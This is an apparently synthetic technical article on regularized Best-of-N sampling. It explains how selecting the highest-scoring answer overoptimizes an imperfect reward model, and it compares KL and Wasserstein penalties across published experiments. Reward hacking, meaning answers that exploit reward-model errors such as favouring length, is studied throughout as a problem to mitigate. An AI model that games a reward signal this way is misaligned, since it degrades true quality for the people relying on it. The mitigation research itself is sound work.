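# Regularized Best-of-N Sampling as a Defence against Reward Hacking

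## Best-of-N sampling and why it overoptimizes a reward model

Best-of-N sampling (BoN) improves a language model's answers without changing the model. For each prompt, it draws N answers, scores each with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. Its known weakness is that reward models make mistakes, so choosing the highest score tends to select answers that were scored too high. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) proposed subtracting from each score a penalty that grows as the answer moves away from what the language model usually produces. This method is called regularized Best-of-N, or RBoN.

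### The selection rule

A language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers y to a prompt x. In this setting, that distribution is called the reference policy, π_ref. A reward model is a second network, usually a language model modified to output a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, so that it learns to score the marked answer higher. Its score, R(x, y), is called the proxy reward because it stands in for true quality, which nobody can check for every answer. Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often measure the proxy's error against the score of a separate, more trusted reward model, called the gold reward.

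In this notation BoN returns

y_BoN(x) = arg max R(x, y), over N answers y₁, …, y_N sampled from π_ref(· | x),

where "arg max" means the answer at which R is largest.

The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes BoN as simple, free of extra training and compatible with almost any model. It works even with models available only through an interface, because it needs only their answers. When preferences change, developers can update the reward model without retraining the far more expensive language model. However, the language model must generate N full answers for every one returned.

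BoN is also a strong method. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) introduced a simulator for research on human feedback and compared several methods applied to the same 7-billion-parameter model. Human judges preferred the original model's answers to those of OpenAI's Davinci003 in 44% of comparisons. BoN raised this to 51%. Of the methods that human judges evaluated, only PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that retrains the model, did better, at 55%.

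### Selecting for error

Suppose N is 4 and the true quality of the four answers, on a ten-point scale, is 6, 7, 8 and 5. The reward model scores the first three correctly but gives the fourth a 9 because it is long, confident and full of bullet points, features that correlated with good answers in the training comparisons. BoN returns the fourth answer, the worst of the four, because the reward model overrated it by 4 points. With only the first three samples, BoN would have returned the best answer.

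Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare picking the highest-scoring sample to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most. Each further sample is another chance to find an answer that the reward model overrates. Reward hacking, or overoptimization, occurs when this effect outweighs the benefit of choosing from more samples, so that harder selection on the proxy reward still raises the proxy score but lowers true quality. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

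Dubois and colleagues found that their human annotators preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and answers with lists 69% of the time. Best-of-16 sampling roughly doubled the average length of the answers, from 278 characters to 570. Some of the added length may have been useful, but a reward model trained on such comparisons cannot identify the point at which extra length stops being useful.

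### Distance from the reference policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) faces the same problem, and its usual safeguard is the one that the 2024 proposal copies. RLHF retrains the language model to earn a high proxy reward, and it charges the new policy π for moving away from the old one:

maximize over π: E[R(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)), with y sampled from π.

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, defined as

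D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))], again with y sampled from π.

The divergence is the average, over answers the new policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become. It is zero when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If every answer the new policy produces is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as before, the divergence is one nat. The regularization strength β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence.

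The exact solution to the objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(R(x, y)/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A large β leaves the reference policy almost unchanged, and a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. The argument for the penalty is that a reward model is most accurate on answers like those in its training data, which tend to resemble the reference policy's own. Its scores for very different answers are extrapolations.

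BoN has no such term, but N does a similar job. At N = 1 the method simply is the reference policy, and for larger N it can raise the probability of any answer at most N-fold. To see how far it moves, rank all answers by proxy reward and let u be the share of the reference policy's output that scores no higher than a given answer. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples it has density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near 1. The chance that BoN returns an answer from the top 1% is 1 − 0.99^N, or about 15% at N = 16 and 72% at N = 128. Averaging the logarithm of the density gives the KL divergence:

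log N − (N − 1)/N.

This comes to about 1.8 nats at N = 16 and 3.9 nats at N = 128, so drawing eight times as many samples adds only about two nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound on the true divergence. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. At most, BoN returns the good output every time, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The derivation fails when single answers carry a lot of probability, because u then cannot vary smoothly. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. At N = 128, this guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if every answer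 has a probability under about three in ten million. Long free-form answers can easily be that improbable, but a yes-or-no reply is not.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of what happens as this distance grows. Working at OpenAI, they took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. On these labels they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they ran BoN against each proxy and tracked the gold reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the results fitted

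gold reward = d(a − b·d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy and the gold reward starts from zero at N = 1. The curve is a parabola. It rises almost in a straight line, peaks at d = a/2b, and from d = a/b onwards BoN does worse than a single random sample. The authors chose this form from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it still predicted well. Larger proxies had smoothly better coefficients.

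Random error in the proxy does not explain why the gold reward eventually falls. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are both normally distributed, then on average the real share of an answer's apparent advantage equals the variance of the gold reward divided by the total variance. With equal variances, half of the advantage is real. The proxy overrates the selected answer, but the answer's expected gold reward still rises with its proxy score, so the curve would flatten without turning down. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to what they call extremal Goodhart: selection favours answers outside the range the proxy was trained on, where the link between proxy score and quality weakens or breaks. Their example is again length, which may always indicate quality among the training answers but stop doing so outside that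 range.

They also found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy. The penalty acted like stopping training early. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings, and it concerns reinforcement learning rather than BoN, but it is a reason to test whether a proximity penalty works instead of assuming that it does.

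The 2022 curve left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and BoN up to N = 8,192. As the number of comparisons M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward grew in line with the square root of log M, though log M itself fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. This growth is slow, since the square root of log M rises by only 41% when M goes from a thousand to a million. More data raises the peak, but no realistic amount makes the reward model safe to optimize without limit.

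Both of these experiments used clean labels, at least in their main runs, but human labels are noisy. Dubois and colleagues tested the effect of noise by training reward models on preferences from simulated annotators, with a set share of the labels flipped at random, and running BoN with increasing N. With no flipped labels, quality kept rising as N grew. They tried noise levels of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and 25% was the lowest at which quality rose and then fell, with the best N around 16. They chose 25% for the simulator for that reason, so the figure is not an independent estimate of how noisy human labels are. Reward models trained on their real human preferences produced the same rise and fall, while those trained on labels from a single consistent GPT-4 annotator did not.

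In an appendix, Jinnai and colleagues tested for overoptimization on AlpacaFarm data. They trained three proxies from Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 preferences, and a gold model from the larger Pythia-2.8B on all 9,600. The proxies' Spearman rank correlations with the gold model were 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36, where 1 means two models order the answers identically and 0 means the orders are unrelated. BoN improved with N up to a point and then got worse. The gold model is small and shares its training data with the proxies, so it is a limited substitute for human judgement, but the pattern agrees with the larger experiments.

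A gold reward model is itself a kind of proxy, a problem that tasks with checkable answers avoid. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and chose among them with OASST, an open reward model also used in the RBoN experiments. They judged the answers only by whether they were correct.

| Task | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
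|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On the last of these, extra sampling cut BoN's accuracy to a tenth of its peak. The harm from a large N evidently depends on how well the reward model suits the task.

### The cost of a smaller N

The obvious remedy is to draw fewer samples, and theory gives it some support. Khalaf and colleagues proved, under a simplifying assumption about the distribution of scores, that as N grows, the true reward under BoN either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. When that change is a peak, they call it the hacking threshold. So where hacking occurs, there is a single best N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that BoN with a well-chosen N is statistically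 optimal when judged by how often its answer beats one from the reference policy, assuming the reward model orders most pairs of typical answers correctly. Even then, BoN remains open to reward hacking when N is too large.

N controls both how strongly the proxy reward pulls the choice away from the reference policy and how many candidates there are to choose from. Going from 128 samples to 16 lowers the bound on the divergence by about two nats, but it also discards 112 answers, including any good ones along with the overrated ones. Jinnai and colleagues start from the observation that a smaller N limits reward hacking but loses part of the improvement that BoN was meant to provide. They propose keeping all N samples and restraining the choice among them with a penalty based on either the KL divergence or the Wasserstein distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

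## How the KL and Wasserstein penalties change the selection

Regularized Best-of-N sampling applies the RLHF objective to one answer at a time. RLHF searches all possible policies, whereas RBoN considers only N very simple ones, one for each sample. The policy π_y gives the answer y every time, so its expected reward is just R(x, y), and the rule becomes

y_RBoN(x) = arg max R(x, y) − β · distance(π_y, π_ref), over the N samples.

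At β = 0 the rule is plain BoN, and a larger β favours typical answers. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) also describes the rule as the RLHF objective restricted to policies that always give the same answer to a given prompt.

The names of the method changed as the paper went through three versions. The April 2024 preprint proposed two variants, RBoN-KL, which uses the KL divergence, and RBoN-WD, which uses the Wasserstein distance. Jinnai and colleagues then presented the work under the same title at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2024. For the computational linguistics conference NAACL 2025, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025) retitled the paper *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, renamed RBoN-WD as MBR-BoN and made it the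 main method. They moved RBoN-KL to an appendix and called it a naive implementation of the idea. RBoN-WD and MBR-BoN are the same rule, so they return the same answer when given the same samples and the same β.

### The KL penalty

The KL divergence averages over the answers that the new policy gives. The policy π_y gives only one, and its probability rises from π_ref(y | x) to 1, so

D_KL(π_y ‖ π_ref) = log(1 / π_ref(y | x)) = −log π_ref(y | x).

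Subtracting β times this quantity from the reward gives

y_RBoN-KL(x) = arg max R(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x).

The second term is easy to compute. A language model writes an answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. The log-probability of the answer is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Each logarithm is zero or negative, so each extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. Long answers therefore tend to receive a larger penalty regardless of their content, and Ichihara and colleagues confirmed this tendency on real samples.

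When β is very large, the reward stops mattering and the rule returns the most probable of the N samples. This is a restricted form of maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, which looks for the most probable text.

RBoN-KL returns the sample with the highest probability under the exact RLHF policy. That policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(R(x, y)/β), and the logarithm of this product is the RBoN-KL score divided by β. However, the policy itself would not usually output its most probable answer, because it spreads its probability over a great many texts. The most probable one may be a short stock phrase that makes up a tiny share of the total. RBoN-KL also counts the reference probability twice. If one answer is twice as probable as another under the reference model, it is already twice as likely to turn up in any one draw, and the rule then gives it a β log 2 advantage in the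 score.

The penalty on a single answer is far larger than the divergence of BoN as a whole. At N = 128, the BoN policy diverges from the reference policy by at most 3.9 nats. For 128 answers to one prompt, Jinnai and colleagues give per-answer divergences that average 1,854 and range from 627 to 5,870. The experiments capped answers at 256 tokens, so the average would be more than seven nats per token, which is surprisingly high for text that the model itself produced. But even values a tenth as large would far exceed 3.9.

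The two figures differ because they are for different policies. BoN draws new samples each time it runs on the same prompt and usually returns a different answer, so its output is spread over many texts. The policy π_y puts all its probability on one text that the model would almost never write again.

Only the differences between the samples' penalties affect the choice, since adding the same amount to every penalty leaves the ranking unchanged. Before multiplication by β, the penalties range from 627 to 5,870, so a β of 0.001 creates a gap of 5.2 reward points between the extremes. A useful β for RBoN-KL therefore has to be very small, and with a slightly larger one, the log-probability can determine which sample is chosen.

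### The Wasserstein penalty

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. People often picture the distributions as two ways of heaping the same pile of earth. Formally,

WD(π_y, π_ref) = min Σ γ_ij · C(y_i, y_j), over all transport plans γ,

where C is the distance between two answers and γ_ij is the probability that the plan moves from y_i to y_j. The amounts leaving each answer must add up to its probability in the first distribution, and the amounts arriving at each answer must add up to its probability in the second.

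Computing a Wasserstein distance normally requires optimizing over transport plans. *Quantization-based Bounds on the Wasserstein Metric* (2025) describes one plan that is always allowed, in which every starting point divides its probability among all the destinations in proportion to the target distribution. This plan is usually not optimal because it ignores distance. But π_y has all its probability at a single point, so this is the only possible plan and no optimization is needed.

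The target distribution needs one approximation. Nobody can list every text that a language model might produce, so Jinnai and colleagues replace π_ref with the N samples and give each a weight of 1/N. The only plan sends 1/N of the probability from y to each sample, and its cost is

WD = (1/N) Σ C(y, y_j), summed over the N samples.

The penalty is the answer's average distance from all the samples, including itself. Because an answer's distance from itself is zero, including it shrinks every answer's average by the same factor and does not change the order of the averages.

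To measure C, the authors use an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Treating each list as an arrow in space, they set

C(y, y′) = 1 − cos(emb(y), emb(y′)),

where the cosine is 1 if two arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The embedding model in the experiments was all-mpnet-base-v2, a public model for comparing sentences.

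If all the embedding vectors have length one, an answer's average cosine with the N samples is its dot product with their mean vector, so RBoN-WD compares every answer with this one mean vector. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the average cosine distance lies between 0 and 2, and RBoN-WD can never overturn a reward lead of more than 2β. RBoN-KL has no such limit that holds for every prompt, because log-probabilities can differ by any amount.

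When β is very large, RBoN-WD returns the sample with the smallest average distance from the others. This is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a method that researchers in speech recognition and machine translation used long before RBoN. It treats each sample as a possible correct answer and chooses the one with the highest expected utility:

y_MBR(x) = arg max (1/N) Σ u(y, y_j), summed over the N samples.

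Here u(y, y_j) is the value of giving y when y_j is correct. With cosine similarity as the utility, u = 1 − C, so the answer with the highest average utility also has the smallest average distance. MBR decoding uses no reward model, and RBoN-WD interpolates between MBR decoding and BoN.

The two penalties thus lead to MAP and MBR, two older decoding methods that translation researchers had already compared. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) describes MBR as the more robust alternative that emerged after several studies found that a model's probabilities do not reliably match human preferences.

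### A worked example

Suppose a model gives four answers to a prompt. A, B and C are similar, while D is unusual and has the highest proxy reward. The distance between A and B is 0.1, and C is 0.2 from each of them. D is 0.8 from A, 0.7 from B and 0.8 from C. A's average distance to the four answers, including itself, is (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.8)/4 = 0.275. The same calculation gives 0.25 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.575 for D.

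| Answer | Proxy reward | Average distance | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 5 | Score at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.275 | 1.725 | **0.625** | −0.75 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.25 | 1.55 | 0.55 | **−0.70** |
| C | 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| D | 2.6 | 0.575 | **2.025** | −0.275 | −3.15 |

D's reward is 0.6 higher than A's, but its average distance is 0.3 larger, so A scores higher than D once β exceeds 0.6/0.3 = 2. A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's, but its average distance is 0.025 larger, so B scores higher than A once β exceeds 0.2/0.025 = 8. RBoN-WD therefore returns D for β below 2, A for β between 2 and 8, and B, which is also the MBR choice, for β above 8. It never returns C, which has a lower reward and a larger average distance than both A and B.

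Now suppose that C is much shorter than the other answers, and that the log-probabilities of A, B, C and D are −120, −150, −40 and −130. C's reward is 1.1 lower than D's, but its log-probability is 90 higher, so RBoN-KL returns D when β is below 1.1/90, or about 0.012, and C when β is above that. A scores higher than D only when β is above 0.06, and by then C scores far higher than both. Because C is short, increasing β switches the selection directly from the answer with the highest reward to the one with the lowest.

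If D exploits an error in the reward model, RBoN-WD with a β of 5 works as intended, because it rejects D and returns the best-scoring ordinary answer. MBR decoding would also avoid D, but it would ignore the reward difference between A and B.

### The case for the Wasserstein distance

Jinnai and colleagues give two arguments for preferring the Wasserstein distance. One is that estimating a KL divergence takes too many samples. This argument relies on a theorem from McAllester and Stratos (2018), *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. If someone knows a distribution p completely but knows q only through N samples, no method that works for every pair of distributions can guarantee, with high confidence, that the divergence of p from q is more than log N.

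The proof compares q with a near-copy that samples from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The divergence of p from this near-copy is at most log N. N samples from the near-copy have at least a one in four chance of including none from p, which would make them indistinguishable from samples of q. A method that is safe for every distribution must allow for the near-copy, so it cannot guarantee a divergence above log N. At N = 128 that limit is 4.9 nats, far below the reported per-answer divergences.

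This argument does not apply to RBoN-KL. The theorem concerns a distribution known only through samples, whereas a language model gives the probability of any answer directly. For a policy that always gives y, the divergence is −log π_ref(y | x), which can be calculated exactly. The Wasserstein penalty does have to be estimated, since it uses N samples in place of the full policy. This is easy because the estimate is an ordinary average of numbers between 0 and 2. For a given answer, 128 independent samples put its standard error below 0.09.

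RBoN-KL cannot run with some commercial models because they return text without probabilities. RBoN-WD needs only the texts and an embedding model, so it works with these models and keeps one of BoN's main practical advantages. That compatibility is a better reason to prefer RBoN-WD than the theorem is.

The paper's other argument, about wording, is sound. KL divergence treats every string as a separate outcome, so two answers that differ only in "I will" and "I'll" are as distinct as any other two. If a model writes "I'll" nine times as often at some point, choosing "I will" there raises the penalty by log 9, or 2.2 nats, and a long answer contains many such choices. The penalty also depends on how many ways there are to express an idea. Suppose a stock refusal and a piece of advice are equally likely overall, but the refusal has one fixed wording and the advice has a thousand equally likely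 ones. The penalty is then 6.9 nats higher for each version of the advice than for the refusal. An embedding model places different wordings of one idea close together, which largely removes both effects.

Later work on training supports this reasoning. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues that KL and related penalties compare the probabilities of identical tokens and ignore similarities in meaning between different ones. In its experiments, a Wasserstein penalty produced better results than KL, including on dialogue with the small open model Gemma-2B. This is only indirect evidence for RBoN-WD, because the paper's method compares tokens while retraining a model, whereas RBoN-WD compares finished answers.

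Jinnai and colleagues also tested whether the MBR score or log-probability better tracks an answer's closeness to the centre of the samples. They embedded the samples for each prompt, reduced the embeddings to a few principal components (the directions in which the samples vary most), and measured each answer's distance from the centre. The correlation between this distance and the MBR score was about −0.57 with two components and about −0.85 with ten, so central answers tended to have high scores. The correlation with log-probability was only about 0.08, whereas a good measure of closeness would have a strongly negative correlation. On German-to-English translation, with embeddings and a utility made for that task, the correlation with the MBR score was weaker but still clear, at −0.39 with two components and −0.67 with ten.

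The strong correlation with the MBR score is partly due to how that score is defined. It is an average similarity between embeddings, so it should correlate with distance from the centre of an embedding space. The weak correlation for log-probability is more informative, because it indicates that a probable answer is not necessarily typical in meaning, and therefore that RBoN-KL and RBoN-WD restrain the choice in quite different ways.

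### Limits of the average distance

Favouring answers close to the other samples helps only if most of the samples are good. Suppose that in the worked example A, B and C all repeat the same false date and only D gives the right one. Every number in the table could stay the same, and RBoN-WD at β = 5 would still return A. The penalty measures only how unusual an answer is, so it penalises a rare answer whether it exploits the reward model or is better than the rest. It therefore makes errors that the language model repeats often more likely to be selected, even as it protects against errors in the reward model.

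The central point can also be a poor target when good answers fall into separate groups. Suppose half the samples ask a clarifying question and half give direct advice, and the embeddings of the two groups are at right angles. An answer in either group has an average distance of about 0.5 from the samples. An answer that mixes the two equally, with an embedding halfway between them, has an average distance of only 0.29, although hardly any sample looks like it. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* describes this problem in dialogue and instruction-following, where several kinds of answer can be suitable. Translation is less prone to it because the source text limits how much good answers can vary. The success of MBR decoding in translation is therefore weaker evidence for the open-ended tasks on which Jinnai and colleagues tested RBoN.

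The Wasserstein penalty can only act on differences that appear in the embeddings. An answer that earns extra reward through confident phrasing or needless bullet points may have almost the same embedding as a plain answer with the same content. Their average distances from the other samples would also be almost the same, so RBoN-WD would choose the higher-reward answer over the plain one, as BoN would.

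## What the experiments found

In the original experiments, RBoN-WD usually reached a higher mean gold reward than BoN, while RBoN-KL improved little on BoN. In a 2025 retest that measured win rates instead, RBoN-WD performed about as well as BoN in most settings and much better only where the proxy reward was almost unrelated to the gold reward.

### The original design

Jinnai and colleagues drew up to 128 answers per prompt from two small open language models, Mistral 7B SFT and the 3-billion-parameter Dolly. They applied every selection rule to the same answers, so no rule had a better set to select from. The prompts were AlpacaFarm's 805 test instructions and, for Mistral only, 2,000 prompts from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between assistant replies. Half of the hh-rlhf prompts test helpfulness and half test harmlessness.

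The proxies were three public reward models: OASST, SHP-Large and SHP-XL. The two SHP models differ in size but were trained on the same preference data. The gold model was Eurus, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that was among the most accurate public ones at the time. For each combination of language model, dataset and proxy, the researchers tried a range of β values on 1,000 separate development prompts, chose the value that gave the highest gold reward, and used it on the test prompts.

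### Where the penalty helped

RBoN-WD had a higher mean gold reward than BoN in most settings, despite its lower proxy reward. It also beat BoN over a wide range of β values, and smaller values of N gave similar results.

RBoN-KL was much less successful. Tuning set its β to 0 in six of the twelve combinations, meaning that it worked best there with no penalty at all. In five of the other six, the best β was between 0.000001 and 0.00001, and performance dropped sharply when β was too large. RBoN-KL improved on BoN in some harmlessness tests, but on helpfulness its tuned β was 0 with all three proxies. The April 2024 preprint had reported that RBoN-KL beat BoN when proxy and gold were weakly correlated, but that comparison used the best β for each test. Since β = 0 is plain BoN, RBoN-KL can never lose to BoN when β is chosen on the test prompts themselves, and chance alone will often put it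 slightly ahead.

The benefit of RBoN-WD depended on how well the proxy matched the gold model. Jinnai and colleagues used each reward model in turn as the gold model and added PairRM, which compares two answers instead of scoring one. The proxy SHP-Large had a rank correlation of 0.66 with SHP-XL, and when SHP-XL was the gold model, the best β was close to 0 and RBoN-WD had little or no advantage. SHP-Large correlated less with OASST (0.29) and PairRM (0.20), and when either was the gold model, the best β was between 0.1 and 1.

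A separate test used the Pythia reward models from the overoptimization experiment. RBoN-WD improved most over BoN when N was large and the proxy had little training data. When the proxy was trained on 4,000 preferences labelled in the same way as the gold model's data, RBoN-WD only matched BoN.

The correlation between proxy and gold cannot be the only factor in choosing β, although the authors call it the key one. The Pythia proxy with 4,000 preferences had a correlation of 0.36 with its gold model, about the same as OASST has with Eurus, yet the penalty no longer helped. A rank correlation over all 128 answers mostly reflects how well the proxy orders ordinary answers. BoN depends on whether the proxy's few top-ranked answers are good, and two proxies with the same overall correlation can differ on that.

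### Choosing β and the running cost

Tuning β requires gold rewards, which a developer who relies on a proxy may not have. In practice, people or a more expensive model would have to judge some answers, but they may not need to judge many. Jinnai and colleagues repeated the tuning with development sets of 10 to 1,000 prompts, and RBoN-WD beat BoN even when β was chosen using only 10 prompts. For each prompt, only the answers that the candidate β values select would need judging, and neighbouring values often select the same answer.

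A β tuned for one proxy does not transfer to another, because reward models score on different scales. For Mistral's AlpacaFarm answers, the tuned β for RBoN-WD was 0.5 with either SHP model and 20 with OASST. OASST probably needs a larger penalty to have the same effect because its scores are more spread out. Low reliability is a less likely explanation, since OASST has the highest correlation with Eurus of the three proxies.

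The largest β the authors tried was 20, and tuning selected it for the OASST proxy on all three datasets tested with Mistral. The best β may therefore be higher, in which case the experiments understate how well RBoN-WD can perform with that proxy.

The penalty adds about 1.5% to the running time. On an NVIDIA T4, a modest data-centre processor, generating 128 answers took 134 seconds, scoring them took 0.1 seconds, and computing the average distances for the penalty took 2 seconds. The experiments did not use software built for fast generation. If generation were ten times as fast, the same 2 seconds would add about 15%.

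### Selecting answers for training

A developer can avoid paying that cost for every user by training a model on the selected answers. Jinnai and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, DPO minimizes

−log σ(b · [log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))]),

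where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and b is a setting of DPO's own, separate from the β of RBoN. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely, and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference policy.

The researchers drew 128 answers from Mistral for each training instruction and scored them with OASST. From these they built two preference datasets. Both used the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one, but one used BoN's choice as the preferred answer and the other used RBoN-WD's. They then trained Mistral separately on each dataset, sampled one answer per test prompt, and scored it with Eurus. Averaged over three training runs, the models trained on RBoN-WD's choices scored higher.

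OpenAI's GPT-4o also gave these models higher ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, for their answers to the first 300 test prompts of each dataset. This is a useful check because GPT-4o is not a reward model of the same type as Eurus. However, agreement between the two judges was only 0.71 on AlpacaFarm and 0.75 on hh-rlhf, so they are not interchangeable. The evidence is also limited because the test used only three runs and one proxy, OASST.

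No people rated the answers in this experiment or the others, which the authors list as a limitation. Every reported gain is therefore measured by another model's scores.

### The 2025 retest

Ichihara and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2025. The team included all four researchers from the original study, so it is not an independent replication. They kept Mistral, the three test sets, the 128 answers per prompt and Eurus as the gold model, and added two proxies, PairRM and the stronger RM-Mistral-7B. They reported each method's win rate against BoN, counting ties as half a win, so a method that always made the same choices as BoN would score 50%.

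The table gives these win rates in percent, next to each proxy's rank correlation with Eurus. "Random" means returning one sample without selection. "Length" is a simple baseline rule that the authors introduced.

| Test set and proxy | Correlation with gold | Random | MBR | RBoN-KL | RBoN-WD | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlpacaFarm** | | | | | | |
| OASST | 0.39 | 20.5 | 36.0 | 47.7 | 50.6 | 52.0 |
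| SHP-Large | 0.29 | 30.3 | 42.8 | 26.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| SHP-XL | 0.35 | 29.4 | 40.8 | 26.2 | 49.0 | 50.2 |
| PairRM | 0.33 | 27.1 | 39.1 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 50.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 48.6 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
| **Harmlessness** | | | | | | |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 46.9 | 62.2 | 54.8 |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3 | 50.7 | 40.4 | 57.1 | 54.2 |
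| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1 | 14.8 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 51.6 |
| **Helpfulness** | | | | | | |
| OASST | 0.39 | 23.6 | 41.4 | 44.9 | 52.5 | 52.7 |
| SHP-Large | 0.38 | 23.7 | 39.2 | 19.9 | 52.4 | 49.9 |
| SHP-XL | 0.50 | 15.1 | 33.2 | 13.9 | 50.1 | 50.8 |
| PairRM | 0.34 | 23.3 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 50.2 |

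RBoN-WD scored between 49.0% and 52.5% in thirteen of the fifteen settings, with an average of 50.6%. It reached 62.2% and 57.1% in the other two, the harmlessness tests with SHP-Large and SHP-XL. The proxy was least informative in those two settings, with correlations of 0.09 and 0.14. The same two reward models had correlations of 0.38 and 0.50 on helpfulness, so they were poorly suited to judging harmlessness in particular.

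With SHP-Large on harmlessness, using BoN to choose from 128 answers was no better than drawing one, since a random sample beat BoN's choice 52.7% of the time. MBR decoding, which ignores the reward model, beat BoN 57.4% of the time. RBoN-WD beat BoN even more often, so the nearly useless reward still helped, and the same was true with SHP-XL. These two cases are the best evidence that combining reward and typicality can work better than using either alone.

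These results are less convincing as a reason to use the penalty, because a better reward model was available. With OASST on the same harmlessness prompts, BoN beat a random sample 73.3% of the time. BoN with SHP-Large was roughly as good as a random sample, and RBoN-WD beat it 62.2% of the time. Replacing the proxy would probably have helped more than penalizing it. The penalty is most useful to someone with a bad reward model and no alternative, but they also need enough trusted judgements to tune β.

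In the other fourteen settings, BoN with 128 samples beat a single random sample, usually by a wide margin. Most of the retest therefore did not involve the severe reward hacking that RBoN is meant to prevent, though BoN may still have been past its best N in some settings. With RM-Mistral-7B, BoN beat a random sample at least 92.9% of the time, and RBoN-WD scored 49.9% on all three test sets. This agrees with the original finding that the penalty has nothing to correct when the proxy is good.

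The regularized rules in the table all scored between 50.0% and 50.7% in the three PairRM settings, so we can learn little about the penalties from them. A β too small to change many choices would produce scores like these. Ichihara and colleagues suspected this for their length rule and reran it with PairRM at β values of up to 5,000, where the main comparison had stopped at 20.

### Length as an alternative penalty

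The length rule was a response to RBoN-KL's bias against long answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its probability under Mistral was −0.88 on AlpacaFarm, −0.92 on harmlessness and −0.85 on helpfulness. Probability was also a poor guide to quality, with correlations with the gold reward of −0.22, 0.09 and −0.10. Ichihara and colleagues therefore replaced the log-probability with a term that counts against short answers:

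y_L(x) = arg max R(x, y) − β/|y|, over the N samples,

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. With β = 20, an answer of 10 tokens loses 2 points, one of 100 tokens loses 0.2 and one of 200 tokens loses 0.1. The rule can easily reject a very short answer but hardly distinguishes between two long ones.

It needs no embeddings or probabilities, yet scored between 49.9% and 54.8%. It did better than RBoN-WD in nine of the fifteen settings, worse in five and equally well in one. Most of these differences were tiny, and RBoN-WD was clearly ahead only on harmlessness with the SHP proxies.

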